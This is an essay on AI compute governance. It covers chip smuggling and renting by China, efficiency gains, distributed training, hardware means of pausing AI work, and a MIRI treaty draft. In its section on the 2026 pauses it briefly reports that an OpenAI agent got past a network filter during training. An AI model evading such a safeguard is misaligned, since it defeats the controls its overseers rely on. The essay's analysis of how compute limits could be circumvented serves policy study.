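The vast majority of the advanced chips recorded as sales to Singapore never entered the country, according to its prime minister, Lawrence Wong. A multinational company may pay for its servers through an office in Singapore while a factory in Taiwan ships them straight to a data centre in Texas or Johor. The accounts record a sale to Singapore because the invoice went there.

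To find smuggled chips, an analyst has to track where chips are delivered, not where they are billed. Suppose buyers in Singapore pay for 100,000 chips, and factories deliver 5,000 to Singapore, 60,000 to the United States and 35,000 to Malaysia. Only the US and Malaysian figures show where to look. If an inspector in Malaysia finds 30,000 chips, 5,000 remain to be traced. An analyst relying on sales figures would find only 5,000 of the 100,000 chips in Singapore and count the other 95,000 as missing.

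### Where China's computing power comes from

Smuggling is only one of China's sources. ChinaTalk added up all the AI chips that Chinese companies own or can use:

| Source | H100 equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
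| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

A companion estimate at ChinaTalk, made by working backwards from the needs of Chinese AI services, also came to 2.8 million. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the estimate takes a minimum of 558,000 H100 equivalents and multiplies it by five, on the assumption that Chinese companies use only 20 percent of their total capacity. If they used 40 percent, the estimate would be 1.4 million.

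Rented capacity is the largest and least certain source. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, argues that renting even a modest share of US cloud capacity could already add more than 60 percent to China's AI computing power. ChinaTalk's figures imply about 56 percent.

The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026) reports that Chinese companies train models in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand, which the US rule of November 2026 now makes harder. The signal delay between China and a foreign data centre is a weak reason to doubt, as ChinaTalk does, that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs. The chips exchange corrections with one another inside the data centre, and the customer only has to send the data and code and collect the result. Chinese restrictions on sending personal data abroad may be a larger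 obstacle.

**Chinese chips** come mainly from Huawei. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Huawei has overtaken NVIDIA as China's leading source of new AI computing power, at least on paper. But Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as NVIDIA worldwide in 2026, and that share could stay around 1 percent through 2028 if Huawei must rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Huawei gained ground in China because legal NVIDIA sales there stopped, even though Huawei's output grew more slowly than NVIDIA's.

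Older chips add little. ChinaTalk estimates that China bought about 320,000 A100s and A800s before the rules tightened, equivalent to 100,000 H100s, or less than 4 percent of the total.

Estimates of how much computing power China gained from the H20 depend heavily on the unit. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which equal 224,000 H100s in arithmetic speed but about 1.8 million in memory bandwidth. Because training relies more on arithmetic speed and inference more on memory bandwidth, China's shortage is much more severe for training than for inference.

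**Consumer GPUs** don't appear in ChinaTalk's total. Tom's Hardware reports that some companies convert gaming cards to AI work, but nobody has published a reliable count. An RTX 5090 D has about 0.3 times the TPP of an H100, so even 100,000 converted cards would add only about 1 percent to China's total. They would add less than that for training because they lack fast links between cards.

### The falling cost of a fixed capability

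A limit on hardware also weakens when developers learn to do the same work with fewer operations. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 200 results on text-prediction tests from 2012 to 2023. It found that the computation needed to reach a fixed score halved about every eight months (95 percent range, 5 to 14 months), or fell about threefold each year. Epoch AI's December 2025 estimate is faster, at about sixfold a year, also with a wide range.

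The effect compounds:

computation needed later = computation needed now ÷ (annual gain)^years

With a threefold efficiency gain each year, a task that needs 10²⁶ operations now will need 10²⁶ ÷ 9, or about 1.1 × 10²⁵, in two years. With a sixfold gain each year, it will need about 2.8 × 10²⁴.

| Annual gain | Operations after two years | Time on 758 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | 10.6 years |
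| Threefold | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 14 months |
| Sixfold | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 3.5 months |

The last column uses the smallest number of H100s that exceeds the US limit on rented capacity, running at 40 percent utilisation with 16-bit numbers. A training run that is impractical on that many chips today could become routine within two years, even if the regulator enforces the limit perfectly.

Efficiency gains do little to weaken a limit on computing power that is meant to keep a rival behind, because the leading developers can use the same improvements and a rival with a fifth of their chips still has a fifth of their computing power. The gains seriously weaken a limit meant to keep a particular capability, such as help with designing a pathogen, out of everyone's hands. To keep up with a threefold gain each year, a legal threshold of 10²⁵ operations would have to fall to about 4 × 10²³ within three years,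 and it would then cover many ordinary models.

### Training across distant sites

A limit on the size of a data centre assumes that a training run has to happen in one place. Public experiments in training over the internet are still small. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, was trained on a trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10²² operations on up to 112 H100s. The training sites combined their corrections to the model only every 38 minutes. The developers reported that the chips did 96 percent as much work as they would have done without exchanging corrections when all the sites were in the United States, and 83 percent when the sites spanned three continents.

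The loss is surprisingly small, but INTELLECT-1 used about 1,700 times fewer operations than a run of 10²⁶. Another group trained Covenant-72B over the internet and released it in March 2026. It has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which took roughly 4.8 × 10²³ operations. That is eight times as many as INTELLECT-1 but still about 200 times fewer than 10²⁶.

These projects show what people can do with ordinary internet connections, but a large company can lay its own fibre between sites. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres, and Epoch AI estimates that the run used about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Google didn't publish how much slower this was than training at a single site, but Gemini Ultra was then one of the best models in the world, so the slowdown can't have been severe.

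Splitting a training run across several sites weakens rules that apply to each site separately, but it doesn't reduce the number of chips the run needs. A run that needs 10,000 chips in one building needs about 12,000 to finish on time when it is spread over ten buildings at 83 percent efficiency. Limits on the total number of chips therefore remain much more effective against distributed training than limits on the size of a building.

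### Small models and longer inference

A developer can also use less computation for training and more for each answer. Suppose a model with 8 billion parameters solves a hard programming problem in 5 percent of attempts. If the attempts were independent, 50 of them would give a 92 percent chance of at least one correct solution, and the user could find it by running the programs. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, the 50 attempts would take about 8 × 10¹⁵ operations, or 27 seconds on one H100 at 30 percent utilisation.

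Real attempts are less independent than this, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. The method also works best where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. But none of the 50 attempts counts towards a training threshold, and a single chip can run them.

Hardware still limits how many people can work this way. A million users who each asked one such question a day would need about 310 H100s running around the clock, or about 3,100 if they each asked ten.

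Developers can also train small models on the outputs of large ones, a method called distillation. Head Topics' *Nvidia AI Chips Still Reach China Despite US Export Controls* notes that the US government has accused Chinese laboratories of training their systems to imitate American models. If that is right, part of the computing power behind a Chinese model belongs to the American company whose answers it copied, and no chip export rule would restrict that part.

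### How much of the gap hardware explains

Epoch AI calculated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the US frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. Most of the leading Chinese models have open weights, so the lag for Chinese open-weight models should be roughly similar. Because seven months is an average over three years, the gap in December 2026 could be larger or smaller.

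A simple calculation gives an idea of how much lag the chips could cause. If the leaders' training computation grows fourfold a year, as Sastry and colleagues found, and each operation becomes three times as useful, their effective computation grows twelvefold a year. A country with less computing power then reaches any given level later:

lag in years = ln(ratio of computing power) ÷ ln(12)

Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States. ChinaTalk's total for China, 2.8 million H100 equivalents, is about 14 percent of the world's 20 million. Without the smuggled and rented chips, it would be about 7 percent. The last two rows below are assumptions about what China would have bought in a free market.

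| Case | US share | Chinese share | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls with no smuggling or renting | 72% | 7% | 11 months |
| Controls as they are | 72% | 14% | 8 months |
| No controls, smaller effect | 66% | 20% | 6 months |
| No controls, larger effect | 61% | 25% | 4 months |

The estimated lag under the current controls is close to the observed seven months, though the inputs are so rough that the match could be luck. On these assumptions, the controls explain two to four months of the lag. Smuggling and renting have shortened it by about three months, removing roughly half of the delay the controls could have caused.

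Prices are separate, direct evidence that the controls restrict supply. Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, and no one would pay that much if legal supplies were sufficient. A developer who pays double for every chip gets half the computing power for the same money, which by the formula above delays them by a little over three months.

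The price evidence is mixed. CNAS cites a September 2024 *Financial Times* report that NVIDIA's AI chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States, which suggests that the shortage was mild at the time.

A lack of money would have held China back even without the controls. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The calculation also leaves out differences in data and talent, and assumes that one developer could use all of a country's chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. If the size of the largest training run depended on sites like these two, the lag would be about 13 months.

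### Two readings of the same data

Supporters of the controls argue that they still limit how much computing power China can get. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that Huawei would make only 2 percent as much computing power as NVIDIA in 2027, even if its production grew very quickly. Janet Egan of CNAS told TIME that limited access to advanced chips "has been the primary constraint on China's AI progress". CNAS also found that, of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 whose hardware was known, only two had used Chinese chips. On this view, smuggling is evidence that Chinese companies badly need the restricted chips.

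Critics note that Chinese models have stayed within months of the frontier with about a fifth of America's computing power. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* suggests that the controls sped up the arrival of Chinese chips, as NVIDIA also argues, and encouraged developers to release models that need less computation.

Supporters and critics of the controls are partly answering different questions. Strong evidence from several kinds of source shows that the controls have reduced China's computing power. The evidence that they have widened the gap between models is weaker, because their likely effect, a few months, is no larger than the normal variation between releases. Critics are right that the controls haven't kept China from building competitive models, but a seven-month lag doesn't show that the controls had no effect, since nobody knows how short the lag would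 have been without them.

How much the leaks matter also depends on what they are compared with. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled computing power is about a third of China's total but only 3 percent of the world's. It also finds that the capacity of newly sold AI chips grows about 2.5-fold a year. If the installed total grows at the same rate, the world adds 3 percent in less than two weeks. Smuggling and renting would both have to grow just as fast to keep their present shares of the world total. Renting is now the larger of the two and is the one the November rule restricts.

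## Using hardware to pause or stop AI work

A government may want to halt a dangerous training run, shut down a system that already has users, or hold several countries to a pause lasting years. Limits that slow a rival by a few months don't help when something has to stop immediately. An emergency shutdown must be fast, while a long pause depends more on being able to confirm that nobody has restarted.

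### What stopping means at each layer

| Layer | What stops | Who can order it | How fast it acts | What else it affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factories | Production of new chips | Governments of the countries with the factories or their suppliers | Months to years | Phone chips and others from the same lines |
| Chip sales | Deliveries | Export authorities | From the next shipment | Scientists and other buyers |
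| Chip licences (not yet available) | Work on chips whose licence has run out | The licence provider | Up to the length of a licence, such as 30 days | All other work on those chips |
| Network links | Training across many servers | The site's operator, or a government with power over it | Seconds | Large scientific jobs |
| Cloud accounts | One customer's work | The cloud company, a regulator or a court | Minutes to hours | The customer's harmless work |
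| Electricity | Everything on the site | The operator, the grid company or a government | Seconds, if backup power is off too | Every other customer on the site |

Shutting down chip factories is the slowest measure but one of the easiest to check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites work showing that satellite images and electricity data can confirm that a factory has closed. A shutdown is therefore more useful for a pause of several years than for an emergency.

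Cutting network links is a more selective way to stop AI work. Without the links between servers, a large training run halts at its next exchange of corrections, but a model that fits on one server can go on answering users. Cutting the building's internet connection stops models there from answering outside users, but training can continue with data stored on site. Cutting the links between servers is less effective against newer equipment. A rack of 72 Rubin GPUs has its own fast links, and at 40 percent utilisation with 16-bit numbers it could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 100 days without any connection to other racks.

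Cutting the grid supply may not stop a data centre, because batteries and generators take over. An effective shutdown order has to cover those as well. Cutting all power would also stop any hospital records or payment systems in the same building, unless the operator can switch off the AI racks separately. At the largest sites, the grid company would want warning before losing so much demand at once.

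Most orders to pause or stop AI work go through the hardware's owner, so they depend on legal authority as much as engineering. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, but the developer has to carry out the order. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) discusses the US Defense Production Act, which lets the president give defence work priority over other contracts. A government AI project might use the act to claim so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that people dispute whether this is feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

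### Checkpoints and copies

A power cut erases the chips' working memory, but not the checkpoints that a developer saves during training. If the developer saves one every hour, the cut destroys at most an hour of work. The full training state of a 70-billion-parameter model is about 1.1 terabytes, which fits on one disk, so the developer could resume on another cluster. To end the run, an authority would have to secure the stored files or keep control of every cluster large enough to continue it.

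A finished model is even easier to move. Its 140 GB of weights would take less than two minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit connection, and two H100s can run it. If a company runs the model in five data centres and a government cuts the power to one, the company's software sends that centre's users to the other four, and the only effect may be slower replies.

The company can stop all five copies quickly because it knows where they are. Nobody knows where all the copies of a stolen model, or one with public weights, are. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) counts between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. Many had public weights, and the paper concedes that preventing people from using those models isn't feasible. Hardware controls can therefore stop a training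 run much more reliably than they can stop people from using a published model.

### The pauses of 2026

Two leading developers stopped some of their own work in 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a two-week pause in one kind of reinforcement learning, announced in August, and a longer hold, until 28 August, on its largest planned run. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. On 20 September an OpenAI agent got past a network filter during training. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI stopped that run and then announced a broader pause covering its most capable models.

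The companies chose to pause; no regulator cut their power and no hardware control disabled their chips. The pauses show that developers can stop voluntarily, but not that anyone could force them to. In July, the public letter *Pacing the Frontier* had called for tools to pace automated AI development. Chip meters and licences could serve that purpose once they exist.

A pause by one country gives its rivals time to catch up. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would reach US companies' level in about six months. A longer pause would need at least an agreement with China.

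### Whether governments have taken up hardware checks

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a regular dialogue on AI, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it would meet by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. Neither passage mentions chips or inspections.

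The November agenda went a little further. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, it covered best practices for testing advanced models and keeping human judgement in control, as well as the incident channel. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that they still disagreed over AI chips and export controls.

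According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi wanted humans involved in all military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a Chinese account that Xi called for AI to remain under human control. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included the military understanding. Even if both countries honour it, neither has gained a way to check the other's data centres. Either country could use the incident channel to request a shutdown, but not to verify that the other had complied.

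No US law has filled this gap either. The pending Chip Security Act would help build the inventory that a pause needs, but wouldn't create a power to stop chips. Bill Foster's licensing plan comes closer, though its purpose is to enforce export controls. VOA reports that another Democratic representative, Yassamin Ansari, wants Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development, while Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

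### A full treaty design

Researchers have drafted agreements for a time when governments are more willing to adopt them. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) sets out a moratorium on dangerous AI development, based on principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a later proposal for a "Global Compute Pause Button", which would combine chip registries and licences with a hardware limit that halts work automatically.

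Scher and colleagues give much more detail. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that considers superintelligence a likely cause of human extinction. Their draft aims to prevent anyone from building such a system until researchers know how to do it safely, which they think could take decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and its hardware rules would work as follows:

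1. Within 120 days, each country finds every cluster with more than the capacity of 16 H100s and places it in a declared, monitored site. Large data centres can stay where they are, and private owners keep their chips.
2. Each country registers these chips and updates the list at least every 90 days. It gives 14 days' notice before moving any.
3. Inspectors monitor what the chips are doing, with help from cameras, power meters and repeated calculations.
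4. If inspectors can't rule out forbidden work, the operator must switch the chips off, and inspectors keep checking that they stay off.
5. Factories can make new AI chips only if inspectors can track them from production to installation.

The draft also allows for remote deactivation, once chips have the necessary features. Its limits on training depend on the number of operations:

| Training | Operations | Rule |
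|---|---|---|
| Any model | Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| New model | 10²² to 10²⁴ | Advance report, and written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site |
| New model | Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model | 10²² to 10²³ | The same report and approval |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10²³ | Banned |

People could keep using existing models, but the draft bans research into more efficient training, because developers could otherwise build more capable models within the same limits. It also bans research into better AI chips and into training methods that work across scattered sites.

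The cluster limit covers memory as well as speed. The draft counts any group of chips with more than 1,280 GB of memory, the amount in 16 H100s, so 14 H20s would exceed the limit. A limit on speed alone would let a company keep 106 H20s outside the monitored sites. Two Rubin GPUs would exceed the limit on speed.

### Do the limits fit together?

The cluster limit is meant to make a forbidden training run too slow to be practical on unmonitored chips. At 40 percent utilisation with 16-bit numbers, this is what the largest permitted cluster could do in a year:

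16 chips × 989 × 10¹² operations per second × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 2 × 10²³ operations

Scher and colleagues use more favourable assumptions for the developer, with 8-bit numbers and 50 percent utilisation. The two sets of assumptions give these times:

| Operations | 16-bit, 40% utilisation | 8-bit, 50% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 18 days | 7 days |
| 10²³ | 6 months | 73 days |
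| 10²⁴ | 5 years | 2 years |

The limit works well for new models, since few people would wait two to five years for a model of that size, but less well for existing models. Someone with 16 unmonitored H100s could pass the 10²³ limit on further training in two and a half to six months. The draft lets officials lower the cluster limit, and one suggested figure is eight H100s, but that would only double the time.

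Hidden clusters are a larger problem. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with around 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite hard to find. Yet 1,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in about a month, and 100 could do it in under ten months. An operator could therefore break the ban with a cluster that inspectors might never find.

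A cap of 10²⁶ operations would be much easier to enforce. A secret training run of that size would occupy 10,000 H100s for almost ten months, at a site that intelligence agencies could probably find. The proposal sets a lower cap because nobody can predict how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because algorithms are expected to improve somewhat despite the research ban. The lower cap gives more protection if everyone complies, but makes cheating harder to detect.

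### The comparison with nuclear safeguards

Most treaty designs take the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model. Its inspectors check that countries without nuclear weapons don't divert civilian nuclear material to make them. Scher and colleagues report that the agency monitors more than 700 declared facilities, using over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. This shows that states will accept permanent monitoring, including by foreigners, of valuable industrial sites.

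Several features of nuclear safeguards carry over to AI. Advanced chips, like enriched uranium, come from a small number of complex plants that are hard to hide, and the largest data centres are also visible. The bargain is similar too, with a country accepting inspections in return for civilian use of the technology. There is also a precedent for including Taiwan, where TSMC is based. Taiwan isn't a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts IAEA inspections under an arrangement that includes the United States.

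The comparison with weapons-grade uranium starts to fail for civilian use, because few businesses need such uranium, while online shops, scientists and frontier developers all use the same AI chips. The world's roughly 20 million H100 equivalents could form 1.25 million clusters at the draft's limit, although the draft forbids owners from splitting up existing clusters to escape monitoring.

Computation also leaves no physical trace. Inspectors can track nuclear material by weight from one plant to the next, and enrichment can leave particles on surfaces that they can find long afterwards. But a chip that trained a forbidden model last month looks the same as one that forecast the weather. The model itself is a file that people can copy, unlike plutonium. Inspectors of data centres therefore have to monitor the work as it happens or rely on records.

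An AI pause would be easier to enforce than controls on plutonium in one respect, because chips fail or become outdated long before plutonium, which remains usable for thousands of years. If factories stopped making AI chips, the stock available for secret training would gradually shrink.

The nuclear record is also mixed. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea left the treaty and built them too. Scher and colleagues accept that precedents show only that such measures are possible, not that they would work against superintelligence. They think a single failure in that case could be fatal. The 1963 nuclear test ban may be a better guide to what states will sign. It left out underground tests because they were hard to detect, which suggests that a first AI agreement might cover only the largest training runs.

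### Could anyone enforce a pause?

An agreement to pause AI work might not hold, because countries could build secret clusters or openly withdraw. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues leaves most chips intact, so a country that withdrew with 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in about a month. Scher and colleagues considered requiring countries to destroy their chips and close the supply chain, after which rebuilding might take a decade or more. They rejected this because the world would lose the benefits of existing AI systems, and they hope that close monitoring would give enough warning.

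A warning is useful only if someone can act on it. The draft starts with diplomacy and sanctions, then permits cyberattacks, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. Such threats might deter a small country, but they are much less credible against the United States or China, which both have nuclear weapons and would have most of the chips.

The inspection procedure has a similar weakness. An urgent inspection of a suspected site needs the agreement of the whole Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of its own territory. Baker and colleagues note, however, that states can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as they do with nuclear inspections. Both countries would also keep their own intelligence services. A pause would therefore last only as long as each country feared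 the technology more than falling behind.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this fear doesn't exist yet. Baker and colleagues reply that political will can change quickly after a shock, citing cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union after the Cuban Missile Crisis. If so, governments have a reason to develop verification tools before they want a pause, because the research takes years and they may have only weeks in a crisis.

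### Who would control the switch

The concern about who controls chip licences is greater for a system that can stop AI work everywhere. Under MIRI's draft, two governments could veto every major decision, their inspectors would approve medium-sized training runs, and an international body would decide which research is legal. Countries outside the agreement could not buy AI chips from its members. A government could also use the tracking of chips and researchers against its critics.

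Scher and colleagues accept that the draft could help authoritarian governments, but argue that the present course is worse. They estimate that if a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. They also propose narrow legal powers, transparency and control by more than one country. Baker and colleagues similarly suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action.

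Shared approval would slow the response to an emergency and, like shared licence keys, has the weakness that one member may not reply. If the rules let work continue without that reply, a member that wants a dangerous run to go ahead can withhold it.

The argument that a pause would concentrate power less than superintelligence also depends on how likely superintelligence is. People who expect it within a few years may accept a powerful inspectorate as the smaller danger, while those who think it is distant or impossible would see the new powers as an immediate harm with little benefit. Limiting the pause to the largest clusters, with an expiry date that governments must vote to extend, would reduce that harm, but it would not stop the smaller secret runs that worry MIRI most.
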